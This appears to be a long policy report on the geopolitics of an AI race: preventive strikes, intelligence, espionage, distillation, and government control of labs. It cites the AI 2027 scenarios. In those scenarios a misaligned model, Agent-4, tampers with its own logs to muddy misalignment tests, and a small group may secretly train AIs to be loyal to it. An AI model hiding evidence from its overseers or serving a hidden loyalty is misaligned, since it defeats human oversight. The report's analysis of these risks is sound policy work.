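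*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that a clear view of a rival's progress can lead to war, because laggards attack once they can tell that they are losing. They can tell if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to "thoroughly obfuscate" its programme. Something similar happens in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that even very careful safety work often fails near the end of the game, because states that are behind start a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its power and values. But people who play such a game already take powerful AI seriously, and real leaders may not.

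Research on preventive war suggests that hidden progress can make war more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in a large and rapid increase in its military power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

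The two arguments differ over whether the leader would stop if it knew its rival was watching. Debs and Monteiro distinguish military investment, which a government chooses, from economic growth, which a government can hardly stop in response to a threat. AI progress has features of both. Companies build data centres to sell services, and a president would find it hard to halt a whole industry because of a foreign threat. If the leader can't or won't stop, seeing its progress clearly only helps the laggard decide when to attack.

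Deterrence needs a delay between an investment and the power it brings, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out. Otherwise the rival sees the investment too late to respond. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden jump from a new algorithm might not, though IAPS would find such a jump surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

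### What a rival can read

Hardware is the easiest thing to see. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can observe, and that a rival could also watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. The paper concludes that the United States probably couldn't come close to superintelligence without China realising. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, adds in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a handful of companies produce most advanced AI chips. Governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power their rivals have.

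It is hard to tell who is using the chips, since companies rent them abroad. Brundage cites a 2025 report that Chinese companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round American chip controls. It is even harder to tell what the chips are being used for. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether a data centre's work is civilian or military. Those signals would also give little indication that a company had switched its chips from answering customers' questions to running AIs that do research, which could be how a takeoff begins.

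Algorithms are almost invisible from outside. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that they drive about half of AI progress, so a rival that counted every chip correctly would still miss that half.

Published models are easy to test, but they show only what a company has chosen to release. In 2025 they were a fairly good guide to a company's progress, because competition had cut the time for outside testing before a release to days or weeks. Two years earlier, according to Brundage, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Governments can now lengthen the delay again by blocking models. In June 2026, according to SDA Bocconi Insight's *AI geopolitics*, the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5, a "twin" of the Mythos model. If the government regularly held back the strongest models, foreign analysts would have to guess what they could do.

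Official statements reveal the least about a rival's progress. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, but as Political Violence at a Glance notes, it would say the same if it were building a bomb. Statements can reveal more about aims. In a piece on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." A reader in Beijing can't learn from this how close the company is to superintelligence, but may well trust American guarantees less, which would lower t in the strike condition without changing b.

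### How an alarm leads to a strike

Suppose Chinese leaders put b, the chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, at 0.3. This is just below the flip point of one third, so they hold back. For simplicity, suppose also that the United States will gain the advantage if and only if a takeoff has already begun.

Chinese intelligence then finds that a leading American company has stopped selling access to its best model and is keeping the chips for itself. Analysts judge this four times as likely if a takeoff has begun as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

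b = (0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) = 0.63.

That is nearly twice the flip point, so China strikes. There is a 37% chance that no takeoff has begun and the company had a more ordinary reason, such as a shortage of chips.

Much weaker evidence would have been enough. A government that starts with a 0.3 belief in a takeoff reaches one third on seeing anything about 17% more likely if a takeoff is happening than if it isn't. It would then attack with a two-in-three chance of being wrong. A government that started at 0.1 would not attack after the same report from the American company, because its belief would rise to 0.31, just short of one third.

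Even that government could decide to go to war because it counted the same evidence more than once. New power lines, large chip orders and fresh concrete may all come from one building programme. If together they are four times as likely with a takeoff as without one, b should rise from 0.1 to 0.31. Analysts who treated them as three independent signs, each four times as likely with a takeoff, would raise b to 0.88.

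The quality of the intelligence also matters. The table uses the same government as before, which starts at 0.3. Its intelligence service either raises an alarm or doesn't, and is equally accurate whether or not a takeoff has begun. The 80% row is the example above.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance of a strike | Chance of a needless strike | Chance of missing a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
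| 60% | 46% | 28% | 12% |
| 80% | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| 95% | 32% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Slightly useful intelligence is the most dangerous kind for this government, which then attacks nearly half the time, mostly by mistake. With no useful intelligence, it stays below the flip point and never attacks. Excellent intelligence prevents most of the mistakes, but the government still strikes in almost every case where a takeoff has begun. To that extent, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is right.

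Better intelligence has the opposite effect on a government that is already frightened. At the baseline of b = 0.8, the laggard attacks even if it sees nothing, so seeing more can only make it less likely to attack. A report that no takeoff has begun would bring b below one third if the intelligence were at least 89% accurate.

### How the watched side responds

The table leaves out the leader's reaction, which *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) includes. In its model, one country decides whether to build a bomb, knowing how accurate its enemy's intelligence is, and can open its facilities to prove that it has no bomb. The more accurate the intelligence, the less eager the enemy is to attack, even after a report that indicates a bomb. This is because better intelligence sometimes makes the first country less likely to build a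 bomb and never makes it more likely to.

A country with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection. Jelnov and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who did not fully cooperate with inspectors before the 2003 war. Proof that he had no weapons of mass destruction would have weakened him at home and in the Arab world, and he thought it might encourage Iran and Israel to attack. In their model, a country can decide against building a bomb, keep its facilities closed and be attacked even though its enemy's intelligence was correct.

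An American AI company could similarly turn inspectors away because they might learn its algorithms, even if it were nowhere near a takeoff. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens a state's security. Inspectors at AI sites might also learn which buildings to bomb.

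Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists both concealment and openness as ways for the side that is ahead in AI to prevent an attack. Concealment makes a strike less likely to work, while openness can calm suspicions about the leader's intentions. Mueller mentions leaving AI infrastructure deliberately vulnerable as a form of reassurance. The leader can't reassure its rival with a data centre it is hiding.

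### When a clear view reassures

A government learns something from finding no sign of a takeoff only if it would probably have noticed one. With 95% accurate intelligence, hearing no alarm lowers the cautious government's b from 0.3 to 0.02. With 60% accurate intelligence, b falls only to 0.22, so the next piece of bad news could easily raise it past the flip point.

Seeing a rival's progress clearly can also make a pause possible. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does and races only because it fears the other is racing. If so, seeing the other side hold back is enough to keep a state from racing. The paper argues that checking need not be perfect because both sides have so much to gain from restraint. It also argues that satellites can already watch for large new data centres without exposing further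 secrets.

This works better for a halt in construction than for a halt in research. It is easy to check that a field is still empty, but a data centre may look the same from above whether or not it is still running automated AI research. The paper also concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms made large sites unnecessary.

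Mutual assured AI malfunction, the regime proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), also requires rivals to see each other's progress clearly, because they can respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage only if they notice it in time. But under this regime, that visibility serves to make threats credible, so a false alarm could lead one side to sabotage the other instead of contacting it.

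### The ambiguous years before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments are deeply unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. Governments that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, and each side's precautions then frighten the other. Kreps compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

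The longer the ambiguity lasts, the more chances there are to misjudge a rival. Kreps therefore thinks faster development could make the world more stable, provided the main governments and companies can follow it through published evaluations, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead.

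Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Hurried companies neglect safety and security, and governments have less time to understand one another. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, whereas AI could transform the balance of power within weeks or months.

The disagreement over whether faster progress makes war less likely depends partly on how much it raises the risk in each month that the two sides are unsure of each other's progress. Speed lowers the total risk only if it shortens this period by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk. If the monthly chance of war by miscalculation were 1%, ten years of uncertainty would carry a 70% chance of war, and one year only 11%. But if the faster pace raised the monthly chance to 10%, the single year would carry a 72% chance.

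Kreps's argument is weakest where it relies on openness. She accepts that a state revealing its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A tight race would make both sides more secretive. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and pictures it as a forecasting tool that several countries could have. If superintelligence instead gave one country a decisive advantage, better forecasts would only help its rival foresee defeat.

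Ambiguity can also discourage war. RAND observes that uncertainty in the race to AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The table supports Kreps's view that vague, alarming evidence is dangerous. But better intelligence is what reduces the mistakes in the table, and faster development doesn't provide it by itself.

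### Early and late visibility

As with belief, the effect of seeing the other side's progress clearly depends on timing. If rivals can count each other's chips and data centres years before a takeoff, a deal is more likely, but the same count during a takeoff makes war more likely, because the side that is behind learns how far behind it is and which sites to attack.

Seeing how the other side uses its chips is more useful than seeing only the chips, because their use can reveal restraint as well as growth. In late 2026 both governments can see hardware fairly well but can hardly see how it is used. METR's assessment of Anthropic, a rare look inside a leading company, mainly showed outsiders that research was speeding up, so they see most of what is alarming and little that might reassure them.

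Chinese leaders' low conviction limits the danger for now. But even if they put b near 0.1, two independent alarms from 80% accurate intelligence would raise it to 0.64. To prove such alarms false, inspectors would need to have access already, since negotiating it could take longer than preparing a strike.

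## Whether espionage closes the gap

Spies can tell the trailing side how far behind it is and can also help it catch up. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, until early 2027. China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

### What a laggard can steal

A laggard that steals a finished model's weights gets the leader's system without training it, but it gets only that version. The theft keeps the laggard close until the leader builds a better model, which may take months or only weeks.

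Stolen research ideas help more slowly, because the laggard still has to train its own models with them. But an idea can stay useful through several generations of models, and a well-placed spy can keep supplying new ideas. The laggard can therefore keep its methods close to the leader's for as long as the spy has access, although stolen ideas don't give it any more computing power.

A laggard can also copy a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training its own model on the other's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that competitors can also use distillation to acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. This requires access to the model but no spy, so a laggard can stay some months behind whatever the leader sells.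 If the leader kept its best model for its own research, the laggard could not distil it.

### The thefts in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 in early 2026 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. China instead steals the next model, Agent-2, a year later. Waiting gets a thief a better model, but it also gives the target time to improve its defences. The thief may have only one chance, because a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security.

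In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the US government to discover the theft within a month and help OpenBrain protect its next models, but he expects research ideas to keep leaking. He assumes that about 0.5% of the American employees who know the most valuable ideas are passing them to China, as spies or under coercion. That is roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He expects the share to peak in 2026 at 1%, or 20 of 2,000 people. OpenBrain then restricts access to about 200 employees. One Chinese source remains among them until August 2027, then loses access as the company cuts the number towards 100.

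If the theft of Agent-2 had failed, DeepCent would have stayed at least six months behind. In the earlier example, the leader won outright with a lead of more than three months, so the United States would probably have become dominant. But OpenBrain's committee would have had six months to spare instead of two when it voted on whether to keep using Agent-4, and that vote was close. A failed theft makes both American dominance and American caution more likely, and it gives Chinese leaders more reason to attack.

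Suppose China's last source had kept access for another month and helped it steal Agent-4 in September. The two countries would have been level, and neither could have expected to dominate the other soon. But Agent-4 is misaligned, so China would also have been running an AI that it couldn't trust and that might even have let itself be stolen. Washington might have responded to the theft with force, since the White House in the story had already asked for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

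### How well companies guard their secrets

Dean uses five security levels defined by RAND, each named for the strongest attacker a company can reliably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker the company can stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | $1 million |
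| 4 | Standard operations by state intelligence services | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

A company reaches a given security level for model weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding kind of attacker from stealing them within two months. In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026. In his forecast, OpenBrain moves to level 4 after Agent-2 is stolen. Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even with a top-priority government effort.

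Ideas are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model take up about two terabytes, while the most important ideas from a month of research might fit into ten kilobytes of text. An employee could memorise much of that and take it to a new job. Dean therefore doesn't expect OpenBrain to reach security level 5 for its ideas until 2028.

Dean also ran anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops, and they largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. These respondents may be unusually worried about theft, but they also know the defences better than most people.

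Strict security slows research, because researchers work faster when many of them can use the weights and discuss the latest ideas. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security team at first mostly cannot impose rules that would delay research. A company racing its American competitors may accept a risk of Chinese theft that its government would not.

### Why a stolen model loses value

A thief with fewer chips than the leader can run fewer copies of the stolen model, so it gets less research out of it. Let r be the thief's research speed as a share of the leader's. If the theft makes the two sides level and their speeds then stay constant, after m months the thief is behind by

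m(1 − r) months.

A thief with half the leader's computing power works at about half its speed, so it is three months behind again six months after the theft. If Washington pooled American chips under OpenBrain, the thief's computing power could fall to one fifth of the leader's, and it would be three months behind in less than four months.

A stolen model also goes out of date sooner when progress is fast. Suppose each new generation of models takes a year at the normal pace of progress. At about twice that pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the next generation arrives in six months. At 13 times the normal pace, OpenBrain's overall pace in August 2027, it arrives in less than a month. The leader might replace the stolen model while the thief is still getting it to work on the thief's own chips.

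During a fast takeoff, a single theft would not keep a laggard close to the leader for long. The laggard would need to steal repeatedly from a target that was improving its security, or have a lasting source of research ideas. A method that halves the compute needed for training helps a company with few chips in the same proportion as one with many. But as AI takes over research, fewer people need to know the latest methods, leaving fewer to recruit as spies.

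### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data.

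Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

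Distillation hasn't closed the gap, since Chinese models are still months behind, but it may have kept the gap from growing. Ahmed named a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models might fall further behind.

The Nvidia affair of November 2026 is more about chips than models. In October, the New York Times had reported that US intelligence agencies had determined that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was passing information to Beijing. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang (no relation), the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) describes a further allegation that China recruited her to influence Nvidia to make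 its advanced chips more available there. She had also run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly routed large quantities of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November but had returned to his post by early December.

The people and organisations involved deny most of this. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. House members who had questioned him two days earlier were sceptical, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing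 secrets* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

On the day Jensen Huang resigned, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not determined whether Alice Huang was a spy. The Associated Press reported that Singapore's authorities investigated her and found insufficient evidence of a crime, though they suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed.

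*Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) presents the Nvidia scandal as the latest example of what governments call a broad Chinese push to steal technology. So far, the public evidence is stronger for smuggled chips than for stolen secrets. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Smuggling also makes model theft more useful, because a thief with more chips can run more copies of a stolen model.

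### How theft changes the case for a strike

In the baseline of the strike condition, Chinese leaders put b at 0.8 and hold back if it falls to one third. Let q be the chance, in their view, that espionage will keep China close enough to prevent a decisive American advantage. Then

b = 0.8(1 − q),

and b falls to one third when q reaches about 58%. Espionage therefore prevents a strike only if Chinese leaders think it will probably be enough to save them from American dominance.

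Whether espionage closes the gap depends on how many thefts China expects to need. The table is based on the assumptions that each theft has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, and that China stays close only if all of them succeed.

| Thefts needed | Chance that all succeed | b | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.16 | Holds back |
| 2 | 64% | 0.29 | Holds back |
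| 3 | 51% | 0.39 | Strikes |

With only a 60% chance of success per theft, China would hold back from war if it needed one theft but not if it needed two. Espionage is therefore more likely to prevent a war in a slow takeoff, because a stolen model stays useful for longer and China needs fewer thefts.

The reassurance can also disappear suddenly. If China is counting on a spy to stay close behind and the Americans catch the spy, b could jump back to 0.8, and China would also lose its best view of American progress. In *AI 2027*, China's last source loses access in August 2027, the same month that hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. Better American security has a similar effect even without a spy to catch. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on American labs keeping their secrets, but if they do, China has less reason to wait.

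Theft makes the leader more dangerous too. A theft that cuts its lead from six months to two takes away four months it could have spent on safety. The leader may then rely on an AI it would otherwise have tested for longer. It may also attack the thief's data centres before the stolen model can do much research there. That would be a war to preserve a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely kind of preventive war.

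A leader that can't keep its models secret gains less from rushing, because its rival soon steals each new one. It might do better to slow down and improve its security first. But a company under pressure from American competitors may not want to wait. And if its security did improve, China's fear of defeat would return.

In late 2026 Chinese leaders' b seems to be well below one third, so they would hold back even without espionage. In a takeoff b would probably rise, and then they would need it. But the leading American companies might by then keep their best models for their own research, which would stop distillation from working when China most needed to stay close.

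## Who controls the leading labs

A company racing its competitors may not want to stop to secure its models or test them longer, but a government could order it to. Governments' power over AI companies therefore affects how fast research goes, how easily spies can steal it and whether anyone can pause it.

### From private competition to a state project

| Degree of control | What the government can do | Example from the scenarios |
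|---|---|---|
| Private competition | Little beyond enforcing ordinary law | The three American companies at the start of the follow-up to *AI 2027* |
| Contracts and security rules | Set conditions for its own purchases, vet employees and help guard the models | OpenBrain until October 2027 |
| Veto | Stop a company from training, using or releasing a model | The president's order to shut down Agent-4 in the follow-up |
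| Joint control | Help run the leading company, and perhaps give it other companies' chips | OpenBrain's Oversight Committee |
| State project | Decide who does what, where and with which chips | DeepCent |

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Washington tightens its control only after something goes wrong. In February 2027, someone in the government suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the tech industry argue that this would ruin what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. These come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. In October, after the leak about Agent-4, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

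China centralizes its AI companies earlier and more fully. In mid-2026 its leader orders them to share their findings, and within a year the best researchers have joined a group led by DeepCent. A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant contains a giant data centre, offices and homes for the researchers. By August 2027 the zone holds 60% of China's AI computing power.

### Pooling the chips

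In the slowdown ending, the president carries out the plan to use the Defense Production Act, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. He shuts down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their chips. Their leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the takeover would be extremely difficult, politically and legally, if the leaders resisted.

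The merger makes up for most of the research speed OpenBrain loses by switching to a safer AI. Agent-4 could make research 70 times as fast as normal, while Safer-1, the more transparent AI that replaces it, manages only 20 times. If research speed grows in proportion to chips, 2.5 times as many chips would raise Safer-1's multiple to 50 and recover more than half of the loss. If OpenBrain had kept Agent-4, the same chips would have raised its multiple to 175, but OpenBrain would have been relying on a misaligned AI for its research. Even in February 2028, when OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, its research is only a third faster (200 times the normal speed against 150).

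In the follow-up, the president uses the same law to make OpenBrain, the leading company, shut down Agent-4 and then sell most of its computing power to Elaris Labs, a competitor whose AI looks more trustworthy. Elaris spends 20% of its computing power on alignment and control. The law can therefore speed up the race or shift the lead to a safer company, depending on which company the president chooses.

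### Security and secrecy

Each additional company near the frontier gives spies another place to steal from. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 70% chance of keeping its model from being stolen for a year. If the chances are independent, there is only a 34% chance that all three succeed. A government that merged the companies would have one set of secrets to guard, and it could impose the strict rules that companies resist.

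Those rules can also silence people who would have raised the alarm. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon contract requires security clearances, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because their superiors fear they might talk to outsiders. Five months later, the public learns about Agent-4 only through a leak to the *New York Times*, which leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee. With better secrecy, there might have been no vote on slowing down.

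Concentration also means an attacker has fewer sites to hit. That raises s, the chance that a strike works, unless the state protects those sites much better than the companies did.

### Who can afford to pause

Amodei argued that democracies can pause only for as long as their lead lasts. The same limit applies to a single company, whose lead may be much shorter than its country's. At the start of the follow-up, OpenBrain is one month ahead of its American competitors and more than six months ahead of China. It can therefore pause alone for one month without losing its lead, but the pause can last six months if the government can stop all three companies.

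Even the company that is trying to be careful gives in to the pressure. Elaris at first keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, because its researchers find that a faster, unreadable method makes bad behaviour harder to catch. By August it is falling too far behind OpenBrain and switches to the unreadable method, though with better tools for inspecting it.

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but that may break antitrust law. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A government could order all companies to pause, or exempt them from antitrust law.

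Domestic competition also helps a government that can overrule the competitors. In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 means going back to an older model. In the follow-up, the government can turn to Elaris's AI, Elara-3, instead. The government orders the two AIs to test each other for misalignment. Human scientists find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs, but the White House decides not to keep running an AI that is probably misaligned. Having a substitute makes that decision easier. The safest arrangement may therefore be several companies under one authority that can stop any of them.

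That authority has to cover what companies do internally. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public and uses it to speed up its own research, so a veto over releases would not have slowed the takeoff. A government with only that veto also could not promise China a pause in research.

### The danger that a few people seize power

After the merger, OpenBrain's committee includes five to ten executives and five to ten officials, one of them the president. Its members control an AI workforce that could soon overpower everyone else, and a few members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to it while they seemed to obey the company and the government.

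Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine how each side would justify this. An executive might fear that the president will order the AIs to obey him personally, while the president might think it crazy to leave so much power with an unelected chief executive. Both motives resemble that of a state that starts a preventive war.

All members of the committee must approve any change to the AIs' written goals, and they can read one another's conversations with the AIs. Safer-1's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. But these measures protect the members from each other much more than they protect people outside the committee.

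American courts, elections and a free press give other countries some reason to think that a president can't simply drop every commitment. If one faction seized power, controlled the AIs and no longer needed anyone's consent, a Chinese government would have even less reason to believe an American guarantee.

### Centralised and decentralised futures

Centralisation is also one of the main variables in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which describes eight futures. In "The New '90s", centralised AGI development strengthens the United States and leaves others trailing, which is close to dominance. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development, which would count as a deal if both powers agreed to the halt and kept to it.

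Whether centralisation helps the leader, as the first two futures suggest, depends on who centralises. In *AI 2027*, China centralises first, which keeps DeepCent in the race despite its shortage of chips.

CFG's *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", progress is gradual and development decentralised. By late 2026 policymakers think that AI won't provide a decisive military edge, and the arms race becomes less urgent. One ending is still chaotic. A research group removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, hackers use it, and the United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of large models.

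In "Big AI", a few companies dominate the market, and one ending raises the possibility that even governments couldn't challenge them. AI can therefore be centralised without being under state control. If one company held all the best AI and Washington could not overrule it, China would face a concentrated American lead with no government able to promise restraint.

### American control in late 2026

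The US government's formal powers over the leading labs are weak. In an accord signed with Trump in September, six companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

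In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

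The government has more power over the labs in private than in public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. These interventions and the blocking of Fable 5 in June amount to an informal veto over some releases.

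A dispute over cryptography tested whether the government could also stop research. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

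On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had told the government promptly, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement did not announce a pause, and days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may be compatible if the request came from elsewhere in the administration.

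Whoever made the request, the episode suggests that Washington can influence what companies publish but may not be able to stop their research. Washington also depended on the companies to report their discoveries, and a company that feared a ban might report less.

The companies are now asking for firmer control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in December. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If China did not wait too, two or three such pauses would use up a six-month American lead.

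David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

### Chinese control in late 2026

The Chinese government has broader legal powers over its companies than the US government has. A 2017 law requires them to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 they have had to register many public AI services with the authorities. Beijing could probably merge its labs faster than Washington, because the companies would have little chance of resisting in court or in the press.

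But a government can have that power without using it. In September, American agencies accused six separate Chinese developers of distillation. That looks more like competition under state supervision than the single project that China starts in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. A secret programme could exist alongside these companies, though it would need many of the same scarce chips and researchers.

### Which endings state control favours

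State control of the leading labs does not lead to any one ending. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from a vote by the same Oversight Committee with the same powers. Control lets a government slow down, speed up or keep a promise, and the result depends on how it uses that control and how its rival responds.

A deal becomes more likely if both governments can stop their own companies' research well before a takeoff, want to do so, and can verify each other's compliance. If either government cannot stop its companies, a treaty it signs will do little to restrain them.

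Dominance becomes more likely if the leader pools its chips when it is already far ahead, keeps its secrets and controls its AI. With a moderate lead, pooling chips could bring war. Using the Defense Production Act to merge American labs would be hard to hide, and Chinese leaders could take it as a sign that the United States was heading for a decisive advantage. Suppose they put b at 0.1 before the merger and thought a merger six times as likely if the United States was heading for such an advantage as if it wasn't. Seeing the merger would raise their b to 0.4, above the flip point of one third, and they would attack.

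In that case, a credible guarantee worth 0.05, a tenth of what China expects if nobody wins, would be enough to hold them back. So a government that takes over its labs has good reason to offer its rival something at the same time.

Loss of control becomes more likely if no government can restrain its companies, because no company can pause alone without falling behind its rivals. A government takeover of the labs doesn't remove the danger if the new managers trust a misaligned AI, as they do in the race ending of AI 2027.

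Washington would be most likely to change how the race ends by gaining the power to stop all American companies from training new models or using them for research. In late 2026, a company pausing alone would have a lead of perhaps a month or two over its nearest domestic competitor, but if all American companies paused, the relevant lead would be the four to nine months they had over China. Nationalisation would also bring more chips and better security, but merging the labs would frighten China, and the government could use the narrower power to pause without merging them first.

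## Whether sabotage or a strike can stop the leader

If the leader's government doesn't stop its own AI companies, the laggard may try to stop them by force. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), neither power bids for sole control of superintelligence, because each knows its rival can see the bid and disable the project, at first by hacking or covert sabotage and, if those fail, by bombing data centres.

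Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a prediction and as advice. In a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the claims before it are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
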